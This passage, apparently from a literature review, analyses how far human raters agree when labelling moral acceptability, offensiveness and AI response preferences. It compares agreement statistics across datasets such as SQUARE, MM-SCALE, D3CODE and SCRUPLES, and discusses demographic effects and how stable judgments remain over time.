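The verdict also depends on whether the cut-off is applied to one rater or to a mean. Schmidt and colleagues note that, for the same grades, their single-annotator alpha of 0.571 is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, while the reliability of their panel means is in a range rated "good" under a common guideline for the ICC. The panel result is more relevant because their analyses used the means, but raters may still have been divided on particular documents.

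Passing a cut-off also doesn't guarantee useful training data. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients poorly predicted how well a model learned from the labels. Frequent random disagreement did little harm, but patterned disagreement caused problems even when agreement was high, because the model could learn the pattern. Artstein and Poesio reply that a model can also learn from meaningless labels, so researchers still need evidence that raters were responding to something real. Both points seem right, but neither establishes a specific cut-off.

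Some researchers have therefore looked for a standard within each task. James cites a proposal to judge agreement by whether a repeat of the study gives similar results. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025), in *Underperformance or Pluralism*, object that a developer cannot tell from a kappa, such as the 0.36 found on one set of moral-value labels, what performance to expect from a model. They score each rater against the others, score the model against the same raters in the same way, and compare the results. Park and colleagues do something similar when they compare their models with a single human rater. Such a comparison can show that a model matches the raters about as well as they match one another, which a general cut-off for alpha cannot show.

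## Agreement figures reported for moral and preference datasets

Published chance-corrected agreement figures for moral judgments range from about 0.2 to above 0.9. Much of this variation comes from what researchers asked raters to judge and which items they selected, so a low figure does not necessarily mean that the raters were careless.

In several projects, raters gave moral verdicts. Lo and colleagues asked how acceptable online comments about disgraced celebrities were, and Park and colleagues asked how acceptable actions set in a picture were. In *SQUARE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) had a language model answer sensitive questions based on Korean news headlines, such as whether school meals should be free. Raters then judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning harmless and not evasive. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) asked raters which of two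 actions to take in each of 100 everyday dilemmas.

Other projects asked raters to recognize a moral theme. Moral foundations theory, a psychological theory, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), raters marked which of these concerns, if any, a Chinese social media post expressed. Preference datasets usually don't mention morality. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), raters chose the more helpful of two AI responses.

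| Study | What raters judged | Scale | Raters per item | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Acceptability of a comment | 1 to 4 | About 6 | Alpha | 0.22 |
| Lo and colleagues | Whether the comment attacks or defends the celebrity | Attack, defend, neutral | About 6 | Alpha | 0.50 |
| Lee and colleagues | Acceptability of an AI response | Yes, no, cannot decide | 3 | Alpha | 0.30 |
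| Shafiei and colleagues | Preferable action, from the dilemma alone | Two options | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.32 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Preferable action, given the consequences | Two options | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.36 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Which action benefits the person described | Two options | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.92 |
| Park and colleagues | Acceptability of an action in a picture | 1 to 5 | 3 | Alpha, ordinal | 0.74 |
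| Cao and colleagues | Moral theme of a post | Ten themes or none | 3 | Kappa, by topic | 0.45 to 0.92 |
| de Langis and colleagues | More helpful AI response | Two options | 3 | Alpha | 0.25 |

Every value in the table describes how well single raters matched one another, not how steady an average or a majority vote would be.

### Judging an action and describing it

The widest gap in the table is between two kinds of judgment that the same three people made about the same 100 dilemmas. Shafiei and colleagues asked each rater to choose an action from the dilemma alone, then again after reading a negative consequence of each action. The raters also picked the action that was better for the person described, regardless of its overall morality. Pairs of raters made the same moral choice about 66% of the time before reading the consequences and 68% after, but they agreed 96% of the time on which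 action benefited the person. With three raters and two options, 66% pairwise agreement means that all three agreed on about half the dilemmas and split two to one on the rest.

The raters, dilemmas and answer options stayed the same, so the difference must come from the question. The raters almost always agreed on which action benefits someone, so they evidently read the text, and carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement about what to do. Missing information about consequences does not seem to be the main reason either, because supplying it raised kappa by only 0.04. The evidence on this point is weaker, though, because raters may have seen the consequences, which were in the same spreadsheet row as the dilemma, before making their first choice, and they may have been reluctant to change that choice.

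Lo and colleagues found a smaller gap between stance and acceptability, in the same direction. Their raters read a summary of each scandal and watched a news video about it before seeing the comments, so they shared the basic facts. In both studies, people agreed much more about what a text described than about whether something in it was right.

### How item selection lowered agreement in SQUARE

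Lee and colleagues labelled their data in three rounds, changing how they picked the responses but keeping the question the same. Over those rounds, alpha for acceptability fell from 0.51 to 0.28, and the share of responses on which all three raters agreed fell from 68% to 46%. The raters came from the same group of 258 people, who had all passed a ten-question test.

The researchers wanted a dataset that would be hard for a classifier, since easy examples make a poor test and add little to training. In the first round, raters labelled 11,354 pairs of questions and responses that had not been selected for difficulty. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and had the language model write six new responses to each question, three meant to be acceptable and three meant not to be. They kept mainly the responses for which the classifier's predicted probability changed most from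 one stage of training to the next. Raters labelled 17,694 of these pairs in the second round and, after another cycle of training and selection, 71,846 in the third. The third round supplied 71% of all the pairs, so the overall alpha of 0.30 is close to that round's 0.28.

Lee and colleagues had tried to prevent this drop in agreement. They had noticed that the classifier was often uncertain about the same responses that divided the raters, so they gave the language model only examples on which all three raters had agreed, hoping it would imitate them and produce cases that were hard for the classifier but not for people. Agreement among raters still fell. Fatigue might explain some of the drop, but a drop this large is what one would expect from a method that searches for borderline cases.

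The three raters answered "acceptable", "not acceptable" and "cannot decide" for one borderline response, which described active fiscal policy as crucial in a downturn. The question was whether the government should spend more to stimulate the economy. In about 40% of the responses that raters labelled as respecting a diversity of opinions, one of the three raters found the response unacceptable. Raters agreed more on why a response was unacceptable (alpha 0.53) than on why one was acceptable (0.25), perhaps because there are more ways for a response to be acceptable.

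The figure of 0.30 therefore describes mostly difficult cases. The first-round figure of 0.51 is a better guide to agreement on responses not selected for difficulty, although the prompts that produced those responses asked for both good and bad answers.

### MM-SCALE in detail

Park and colleagues report an alpha of 0.74 for *MM-SCALE*, much higher than the other acceptability figures in the table. They made 8,444 pictures with image generators and paired each with several written actions, 21,977 in total. One picture came with three actions: owning up to a theft and returning what was stolen, letting someone back in who has stolen from you before, and feeling guilty after stealing something. Raters saw three to five such actions at a time. They worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To take part, they had to have completed more than 1,000 tasks with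 an approval rate above 95% and pass a test on using the scale.

The actions vary widely in how acceptable people found them. Rounded to whole points, the mean rating was 1 for 8% of the actions, 2 for 13%, 3 for 20%, 4 for 38% and 5 for 20%. These means have a standard deviation of about 1.2, while the three ratings of a single action have a standard deviation of 0.68 on average. This wide range and the use of ordinal distance both help produce a high alpha.

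An average standard deviation of 0.68 indicates a fair amount of disagreement. Ratings of 3, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of about 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the formula, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.8 or 1. Disagreement about the typical action falls between these two cases. The benchmark's labels are more reliable than single ratings because each is the mean of three. If 0.74 is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the labels is about 0.90 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

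Raters also recorded whether the text, the picture or both had decided their judgment, and their agreement on this had an alpha of 0.71. They agreed 82% of the time when the text was decisive and 61% of the time when the picture was. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to pictures being more ambiguous than explicit text. Some of the disagreement over acceptability may therefore come from raters relying on different evidence.

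The human score of 72% (95% confidence interval 71% to 73%) for ordering two actions from the same picture came from a leave-one-rater-out test. Park and colleagues set one rater aside, let the other two decide which action was more acceptable, and checked whether the excluded rater had put the two actions in the same order, with half a point for a tie.

How far the score rose depended on which disputed actions the researchers removed:

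| Actions removed | Human score |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| One rater answered 1 and another answered 5 | 74% |
| The 10% with the highest standard deviation | 75% |
| The 20% with the highest standard deviation | 78% |
| Standard deviation above 1 | 80% |

Part of this rise is automatic, because the standard deviation is based on all three ratings, including the tested rater's, so the filter removes many of the cases in which that rater differed from the others. The 80% figure measures how people do on actions they mostly agree about, and it isn't evidence that the removed ratings were mistakes.

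The 72% is also lower than expected from the other figures. When the mean ratings of two actions are at least a point apart, and raters typically differ by less than a point, most raters should put the two actions in the same order. The figure may be lower because the actions in these pairs were more disputed than average. A high alpha across thousands of pictures did not guarantee that one person's ratings would reliably order two actions in the same picture.

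### Whether the interface inflated agreement

AI could influence the ratings in *MM-SCALE* because the interface, MORALE, prompted raters to reconfirm answers that were far from a model's prediction. When an answer was close to the prediction, the interface prompted the rater to write another action for the same picture. The model could not overwrite a rating, but since every rater saw the same kind of prompts, these might have moved their answers closer together and made agreement look higher than it was.

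Raters changed their answer in 366 cases, or 6.9% of the 5,284 reconfirmations and 1.7% of all the actions. Changes this rare cannot have had much direct effect on alpha. Even if one rater in each of the 366 cases had been two points away from two others who agreed, and then moved to join them, alpha with squared distances would have risen by less than 0.02.

The count of changed answers may miss some of the model's influence on raters. People who learn that some answers trigger an extra step may start to avoid those answers, and a rating adjusted in advance isn't counted as a change. This matters more on a platform where people are paid by the task and want to finish quickly. The count also doesn't show whether the raters who changed their answers moved closer to each other or only closer to the model.

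The model also influenced which actions entered the dataset. Raters wrote new actions when the model had agreed with them, so pictures that were easy to judge may have gained actions faster, which would tend to raise agreement. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the process with a different model and so cannot rule out that the model affected which actions raters proposed.

They did check that removing all the reconfirmed actions changed one of their scores for AI models by less than 0.01. But that score measures how well a model ranks actions across the dataset, not how well raters agree, and it was between 0.93 and 0.95 for every model they tested. A score that varies so little between models is unlikely to reveal a modest bias in the ratings. To measure the interface's effect on agreement, researchers would need a second group of people to rate the same actions without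 prompts from a model.

### Earlier datasets and moral themes

Some earlier datasets recorded disagreement as part of the data instead of summarizing it with an alpha or kappa. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains about 32,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote in the comments for one of five verdicts: the author is wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or more information is needed. The dataset includes the number of votes for each verdict, with a median of eight votes per story.

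Lourie and colleagues estimated the best score anyone could achieve instead of reporting an agreement coefficient. They imagined a predictor that knows exactly what share of the community would give each verdict, and estimated how well it would predict the recorded labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases the predictor finds. The ideal predictor scored 0.71 rather than 1 because the recorded votes are a small sample from a divided community. People scored 0.49 and random guessing scored 0.19.

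The same project included 10,000 pairs of short actions for which paid raters chose the less ethical one. People scored 0.80 on this task, the ideal predictor scored 0.85, and guessing scored about 0.50. The task was easier partly because it had two options instead of five, and probably also because the researchers paired actions at random, which often produced lopsided comparisons. In one pair, all five raters thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

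Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes and colleagues, 2020) contains about 292,000 short rules about everyday conduct. Its raters estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, so the agreement figures are predictions and may be wrong. Lo and colleagues based their acceptability question on this dataset.

Corpora built on moral foundations theory report agreement more often, but the figures vary widely. In *MoralCLIP* (2025), people labelled 200 images, and alpha ranged from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care. These values were similar to, and in some cases higher than, those for two well-known earlier collections of labelled tweets and Reddit comments. Agreement was much higher in *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual set of hate speech, where kappa was above 0.60 for all eleven categories, but this covers only the Portuguese posts because each of the other languages had a single rater.

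Cao and colleagues report agreement separately for seven topics, all labelled by three extensively trained students. Kappa was 0.92 for posts about protecting animals and 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. They suggest that some topics are explicitly moral while others contain many ambiguous posts. If they are right, how skilled the same trained raters appear can depend on the topic. Raters for these corpora also label which moral concern a text expresses, and two people can agree that a post is about loyalty while disagreeing about whether the loyalty is admirable.

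### Agreement in general preference data

Developers train many AI models on preferences about helpfulness or overall quality, and people disagree about these too. For a widely used preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement with the raters, where guessing would give 50%. De Langis and colleagues, who cite this figure for comparison, had three new people choose between the responses in each of 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of the dataset. The new choices matched the original ones 59% of the time.

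Among the new raters, alpha was 0.25, which is about the same level of agreement as 59% or 63% despite the lower number. When two answers are equally common, an alpha of 0.25 means that two raters match about 63% of the time and all three agree on about 44% of the pairs. The original dataset had only one rater per pair, so roughly four in ten of the sampled preferences would have been reversed if a different person had rated them.

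The study was mainly about how people read before they choose. The 300 participants saw blurred text and had to move the mouse over it to reveal the words, which let the researchers record what they read, in what order and for how long. In 54% of cases, participants went back to a section they had already left. They often did not read to the end, so they could miss a serious error late in a response. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose.

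Raters who disagreed skimmed about as much as raters who agreed, revealing 57% of the words for long enough to read them, compared with 58%. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses and read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, as one would expect if many disagreements came from close calls rather than carelessness. But re-reading in general was more common among raters who agreed, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign of careful review. The differences are small, and the study cannot show that any reading habit caused agreement or disagreement.

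### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The actions in *MM-SCALE* cover the whole range from unacceptable to acceptable, while *SQUARE* concentrates on borderline responses. The table therefore doesn't show that *MM-SCALE* had better raters, or that people agree three times as well about pictures as about celebrity gossip. If the two groups of raters had swapped datasets, *MM-SCALE* might well still have had the higher agreement figure.

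When items all get similar scores, alpha can fall below zero even if the raters are close. In a non-moral example, *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored the quality of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their coherence scores differed by less than half a point on average, and 92% were within a point of each other, but alpha was −0.04. The scores varied so little from item to item that even these small differences between raters were as large as chance would produce.

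The number of answer options also affects agreement. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), four experts rated how certain people sounded in comments on moral situations. The researchers chose a four-point scale because a preliminary test with five points had given an alpha of only 0.58. The final labels reached 0.69. Fewer options make it easier to agree but record less detail, so the higher alpha does not necessarily mean better data.

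The effect was larger in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), where people and an AI classifier sorted moral verdicts into five classes. Kappa between the classifier and individual people was 0.35 to 0.45 with five classes and 0.79 to 0.90 with only two. Most of the disagreements were evidently between neighbouring classes, which ordinary kappa treats as complete disagreements. Someone comparing the five-class figure with an ordinal alpha from another dataset would think the raters differed when the difference came from the formulas.

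Lopsided answers also distort comparisons of alpha, which can be low even when raters almost always agree. Raters in *SQUARE* checked whether each question was understandable before judging whether the response was morally acceptable. All three agreed on understandability in 98% of cases, but alpha was only 0.13. They were unanimous on acceptability less than half the time, yet alpha was higher, at 0.30.

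Projects also differ in whom they recruit and whose answers they keep. For the paired actions in *SCRUPLES*, Lourie and colleagues vetted raters with a program that scores people by how well they agree with others. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove thoughtful people with unusual views. Both effects raise agreement. Lo and colleagues recruited activists, researchers and students with an interest in the subject and dropped only those who had completed a third of the task or less. Their low alpha may partly reflect a wider range of opinion among the people they kept.

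*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports an inter-annotator alpha of about 0.63 among five language models that annotated the moral themes in two sets of dilemmas. Language models learn from much of the same text and may share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence of how far people would agree.

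## Surveys that compare groups of raters

Surveys that record raters' backgrounds have found real differences between groups, but these are small compared with the differences within each group. Background may still matter in a particular case. The rater who gave the father a 4 may be a parent, and the one who gave him a 2 may come from a country where teenagers expect more privacy. But a developer probably couldn't predict most disagreement from a short questionnaire about background, or deal with it by recruiting the right mix of people.

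### Separating groups, people and items

In these surveys, many people from known groups rate the same items, or overlapping sets of them. Comparing group averages directly can mislead, since one group may have received worse items or may include a few very strict people. Researchers therefore often fit a mixed model, which splits each rating into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta_{g(j)} + u_j + v_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

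Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of item $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $\beta_{g(j)}$ is the shift for the rater's group, $u_j$ is how much higher or lower this person rates than the rest of the group, and $v_i$ is how far above or below average people in general rate the item. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, includes the person's particular reaction to that item as well as slips and passing moods. If the average is 3.2, a rater's group is 0.1 higher, she is 0.5 more lenient than her group, and the father's scenario is 0.4 below average, the model predicts a rating of 3.4. If she answers 4, the remainder is 0.6.

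The terms $u_j$ and $v_i$ are called random intercepts, and leaving out the one for raters can make group differences look far more certain than they are. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, showed this with POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people in the United States each rated how offensive about 50 online comments were. Without a random intercept for raters, people aged 25 to 29 scored comments 0.30 points lower than the reference age group, with a p-value far below 0.001. Adding the intercept left the estimate at 0.30 but more than tripled its standard error, and the p-value rose to 0.06. The other significant effects of age, race, gender and education also lost significance. The model without the intercept treats one person's 50 ratings as independent evidence about that person's age group, even though they all reflect how strict that person is. The differences may still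 be real, but 262 people are too few to establish them.

### Offensiveness across 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The researchers picked half of the comments because earlier toxicity scores suggested people would disagree about them, and most of the rest because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. Participants then answered a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

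*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion paper by the same team (Davani, Díaz and colleagues), analysed regional differences. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries, on a scale that evidently starts at 0. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Adjusting for age, gender or socio-economic status did not remove the differences, and neither did giving half the raters a definition of extremely offensive language.

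Ratings within a region had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5, three to four times the largest gap between regional averages. Part of that spread comes from differences between the comments. In the mixed model, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, those between countries for 2.9%, and those between regions for 0.7%.

Differences in how people answer surveys may also explain some of the regional gap. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa, even though English is the main language in most of the countries in the first three regions. People who differ in their willingness to admit confusion may also differ in their willingness to use the top of a scale.

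Moral values explained part of the regional differences, mainly through care and purity. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 for purity. These results support a weaker claim than Davani and colleagues' conclusion that moral values play a far more important role than region. The 39.5% covers every consistent difference between people, including how they interpret the scale. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of one point, they would contribute only 0.14², or 0.02, to a total variance of about 1.8, which is roughly 1%. The coefficient for a country's average care score was larger, at 0.27, but it was not significant (p = 0.087), perhaps because there were only 21 countries to compare.

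### American and German ratings of AI responses

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany about AI responses to prompts on gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

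Men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did, which means that their odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower, not that their scores were. For this analysis, the researchers merged the five-point scale into disagree, neutral and agree, and fitted a mixed model for ordered categories. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. Black participants gave ratings "44% higher" than White participants on emotional awareness, which is also a difference in odds. If 40% of White participants agreed that a response showed emotional awareness, about 49% of otherwise similar Black participants would.

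Political views, ethnicity, age and country had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 such effects across the five qualities. Seven had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, where three or four would be expected by chance alone. The gender difference in toxicity ratings (p = 0.002) would not be significant after a strict correction for 70 tests, but the gender difference in stereotypical bias probably would be.

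The paper also reports "pervasive disagreement", with ratings varying in 85.3% of cases. This counts any variation on the five-point scale, so a response that two people rate "agree" and a third rates "strongly agree" is a case of disagreement. If three raters held the same view of every response, but each picked the matching point only half the time and otherwise picked one of its two neighbours at random, their ratings would vary on 84% of responses.

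Agreement within groups is more informative. People of the same gender or political leaning did not agree closely on toxicity, so neither gender nor politics explains most of the disagreement. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. It was 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. The figure for Black raters is the least certain, because the survey's 138 Black participants gave 690 toxicity ratings spread over 1,761 responses, so few responses had two Black raters.

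### Why an average difference explains so little disagreement

Men's and women's average ratings can differ even when raters of the same gender disagree almost as often as raters of different genders, so a difference in averages doesn't show that gender is why raters disagree. For the response that 40% of women and 35% of men call toxic, two randomly chosen women disagree 48% of the time and two men 45.5% of the time, for an average of 46.75%. A woman and a man disagree 47% of the time, which is only 0.25 percentage points more. In general, if the shares in two groups are $p$ and $q$, disagreement between the groups exceeds the average disagreement within them by $(p-q)^2$, so even a gap of 20 percentage points adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement.

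Data from several surveys fit this arithmetic. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of raters in D3CODE, POPQUORN and DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Overall, raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same demographic group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

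Davani and colleagues found much the same with a chance-corrected measure. Agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, and 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and everyone else. They also sorted raters into six groups by moral profile, none of which matched a region. Agreement was 0.18 in one group, whose members had little concern for purity, but below 0.10 in two others. Moral profile therefore did not consistently predict agreement better than region did. In the much smaller study of comments about disgraced celebrities, Lo and colleagues found no significant link between the demographic traits and moral values of their 57 raters.

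In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. The model had no random intercept for raters, so the objection to the original POPQUORN analysis applies to these results too. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variance, far more than the raters' traits did.

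| Dataset | Traits of raters | Share explained | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Country and region | 3.6% | All variance |
| D3CODE | Any one demographic trait | At most 6.2% | Variance within items |
| POPQUORN | Any one demographic trait | At most 2.6% | Variance within items |
| DICES | Any one demographic trait | At most 1.7% | Variance within items |
| PluriHarms | Demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% | All variance |
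| PluriHarms | The same, with combinations of traits | 6.9% | All variance |

A trait's share of the total variance understates how much it contributes to disagreement, because the total includes differences between items that all raters recognize. The model in the last row, however, has 24 predictors and only 100 people, so it will fit some of the differences between those people by chance and overstate how much the predictors explain. Even after correcting for both problems, the traits would probably explain less than half of the disagreement.

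Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. A developer who knows that a rater is a woman, a conservative or a Brazilian can predict little about how that person will rate a given item.

### Raters and texts in combination

A group's average rating may be close to that of other groups even if the group reacts differently to certain texts. The formula above misses this because it shifts a group's ratings by the same amount on every item. Maurer and colleagues looked for interactions between rater traits and text features in four datasets of harmful language, using up to 19 traits and more than 300 features. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they interpreted only the effects that remained.

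In POPQUORN and a dataset on hate speech, no rater trait had a remaining effect by itself. Of the 22 remaining effects, 16 were features of the text, such as the number of words with negative sentiment. Most of the others combined a rater trait with a text feature. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Some effects combined two rater traits. Among the hate speech raters, for example, the gap between age groups was widest at the political extremes, and its direction at one extreme was the reverse of its direction at the other.

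The researchers also split D3CODE's raters at random into two halves and analysed each separately. Concern for care was the only trait that had an effect by itself in both halves. Roughly half of the remaining effects appeared in both, so a single survey of this kind may well find patterns that a second, similar group would not show. The method is deliberately strict, so an effect that it removes may still exist.

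In the fourth dataset, on toxic comments, the two most consistent predictors of the toxicity rating were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater wanted it removed. Both questions ask for much the same judgment as the rating itself, so they do little to explain it.

### Predictions about moral rules

In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) reanalysed part of Social Chemistry 101, a collection of short rules about everyday conduct. They obtained demographic information on 100 raters who had judged 400 rules, such as "It's rude to mislead people about your health," with 50 raters per rule. The raters were guessing public opinion, so they could give different answers while sharing the same moral views.

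The paper gives an alpha of −0.032 for all the human raters, which would mean no agreement beyond chance. But with 50 ratings per item, alpha cannot fall below about −1/49, or −0.02, under any of the usual distance functions, so −0.032 cannot be the ordinary alpha for these individual answers. The paper describes treating a group of people as a single annotator, which might explain the number.

It mainly compared groups of raters with 11 language models. The models' answers were usually closest to those of people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. Galarnyk and colleagues compared each model's answers with each group's most common answer, which is noisier for small groups. The never-married and childless groups were the largest in their categories, so their size may partly explain why they appeared closer to the models. The sample also provides little evidence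 about race, since 83 of the 100 raters were White.

### When one group supplies most of the labels

A difference between groups that barely affects whether two people agree can still change a dataset. If women call 40% of responses toxic and men call 35% toxic, an all-female pool will label about 4,000 of 10,000 responses toxic, and an all-male pool about 3,500. Hiring more people from the same pool does not help because, as Wang and colleagues explain, averaging reduces individual quirks but does not remove the group's shift. More raters do make the shift easier to detect. If raters' scores for a comment have a standard deviation of 1.2, the mean of three raters has a standard error of about 0.7, too large to reveal the 0.39-point gap between the Arab countries and Oceania. With 100 raters the standard error is 0.12, small enough to detect the gap.

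A small amount of extra disagreement between groups can reflect a much larger difference in their ratings, because the extra disagreement depends on the square of the gap. An extra 3.1 percentage points is what one would see if the groups typically differed by about 18 percentage points on each item. A majority vote can magnify an even smaller difference. If 55% of one group and 45% of another find a comment offensive, large panels drawn from each group will probably give it opposite labels.

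Davani and colleagues list comments whose majority label changed from region to region. For example, most raters in four regions (the Arab countries; South Asia and Singapore; Latin America; and North America) found a comment about adultery, abortion and "God's law" offensive, while most raters in the other four regions did not. Some reversals like this would occur by chance, since each comment had around four raters per region and there were thousands of comments to choose from.

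Comparing many labels at once gives stronger evidence. Scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, correlated most strongly with majority votes from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least strongly with those from the Sinosphere and Oceania. Davani and colleagues suggest this may reflect where labelling companies recruit, though the tool measures toxicity, whereas their raters judged offensiveness. Ali and colleagues found modest differences between models trained on different groups' ratings.

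Demographic information is more useful to a developer for checking the balance of a rater pool than for explaining why two particular raters disagree.

### From offence to moral acceptability

Few of these surveys asked about moral acceptability. Lo and colleagues asked about acceptability, but only of comments about celebrities. D3CODE and POPQUORN measured offensiveness, the other two datasets in *Who and What?* measured hate speech and toxicity, DICES concerned safety, and PluriHarms concerned the harmfulness of requests. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and four other qualities, none of which was moral acceptability. These judgments overlap with moral ones but can differ from them. Someone may find a joke offensive and still think it acceptable to tell, or find nothing offensive in a polite letter evicting a sick tenant and still think the eviction wrong.

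The statistical lessons also apply to moral ratings, since they do not depend on what raters are asked. Group effects may differ in size, however, because they already vary between seemingly similar tasks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic traits, especially age, strongly predicted ratings in one toxicity dataset but only weakly predicted judgments of conversational safety.

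Group membership could matter much more for moral questions on which religious or political communities disagree. For instance, raters' religion might predict many of their ratings on abortion, but it would probably be less useful for predicting who gives the father a 2 and who gives him a 4.

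## Repeat studies: whether raters agree with themselves

The rater who gave the father a 4 might give him a 2 next week, and the only way to find out is to ask her again. If her rating does change, part of her disagreement with the other two raters does not come from any lasting difference between them, and no questionnaire about her background or values would have predicted that part.

Researchers seldom measure whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it. More than half of those were about machine translation. Fifteen did not make clear how long raters waited before seeing an item again, and most of the others repeated items within a single session, when raters may remember their first answer.

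### How wavering limits agreement

Suppose a large group judges whether an action is acceptable, and half of the answers are "yes". Perhaps half the people would always say yes and the other half always no, or perhaps everyone is torn and in effect tosses a coin. Two randomly chosen people agree half the time in either case, so asking each person once can't distinguish the two cases. If the researcher repeats the question, people in the divided group agree with themselves every time, while people in the torn group do so only half the time.

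Most real groups fall somewhere between the two. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular rater says "acceptable" on a given occasion, and let a bar mark an average over raters. If answers on different occasions are independent, then

$$\underbrace{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement between two raters}} = \underbrace{2\,\overline{p(1-p)}}_{\text{one rater's disagreement with herself}} + 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

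The last term measures how much raters differ in their tendencies. It is zero when they all have the same tendency, but they still disagree with one another as often as each disagrees with herself. Average self-agreement is therefore a ceiling on average agreement between raters, and recruiting more similar people can raise agreement only as far as that ceiling. Ratings collected only once give the left-hand side of the equation but can't show how it divides between the two terms on the right.

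### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to cause one person's death to save others. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". They judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize.

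About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by nearly two points on average. About 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person now favoured an act they had opposed, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points and made up 8% of ratings for the surgeon case and 20% for the gas case. Changes were common across participants, with 95% changing at least one rating and 54% reversing at least one. Only about 5% reversed three or more, so a few unreliable people did not cause most of the changes.

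The correlation between the two weeks' ratings averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. If each rating combines a lasting view with a temporary deviation, the correlation estimates the share of variance in a dilemma's ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. That share would be about two thirds on average, with temporary deviations accounting for the rest. But like alpha, the correlation depends on how much the answers vary. The surgeon dilemma had the fewest changes but a below-average correlation of 0.61, probably because most people gave similar answers, so the few large changes had a large effect on it.

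Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people might have changed their answers for good reasons, in which case the changes should usually last. They asked participants to judge the dilemmas a third time after another week, and 241 gave usable answers. People who had changed their rating of a dilemma between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. For reversals, the odds were about five times as high.

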